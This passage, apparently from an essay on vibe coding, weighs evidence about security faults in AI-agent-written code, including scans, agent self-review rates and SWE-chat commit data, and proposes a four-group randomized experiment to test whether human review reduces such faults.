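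Published failures also give a distorted picture because unread code that works rarely makes the news. Scans of many sites partly correct for this. Palmer's script found no inadequate rules in 1,475 of the 1,645 projects, though it checked for only one kind of fault. Michels and colleagues cite a scan by Escape.tech that found 2,038 serious vulnerabilities in about 1,400 vibe-coded applications. Neither scan included a matching group of applications that people wrote by hand or read carefully, so it is unclear how many of the faults are due to vibe coding.

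Some evidence suggests that a check would have caught many of the faults. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. But the researchers tested this only on code they knew to be vulnerable, so the figure doesn't show how often agents would raise false alarms about sound code. The reviewers were also AI agents, not people. In SWE-chat, commits that people and agents wrote together had fewer security warnings than agent-written ones, but the two sets of commits may have been for different kinds of work.

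An experiment could separate these causes. Agents would write changes for both beginners and experts, and researchers would randomly assign each change to one of four groups. Nobody would read the changes in the first group. The builder would read those in the second, and an experienced programmer who had not requested them would read those in the third. The fourth group would get only automated tests and a security scan, to show whether these work as well as reading. Security testers who didn't know each change's group would then look for faults in all of them.

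Random assignment would make the code in the four groups similar at the start, so later differences would come from the checks. The unread group would also show how much the builder's experience matters when nobody reads the code. Researchers could measure cognitive debt by timing the same builders as they repair or extend the code six months later.

The experiment would have to be large, because serious faults are rare. If 2% of unread changes and 1% of read ones contained a serious fault, researchers would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company the size of Meta, whose automated system has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, could collect that many quickly, but finding enough experienced programmers to read them carefully would be harder.
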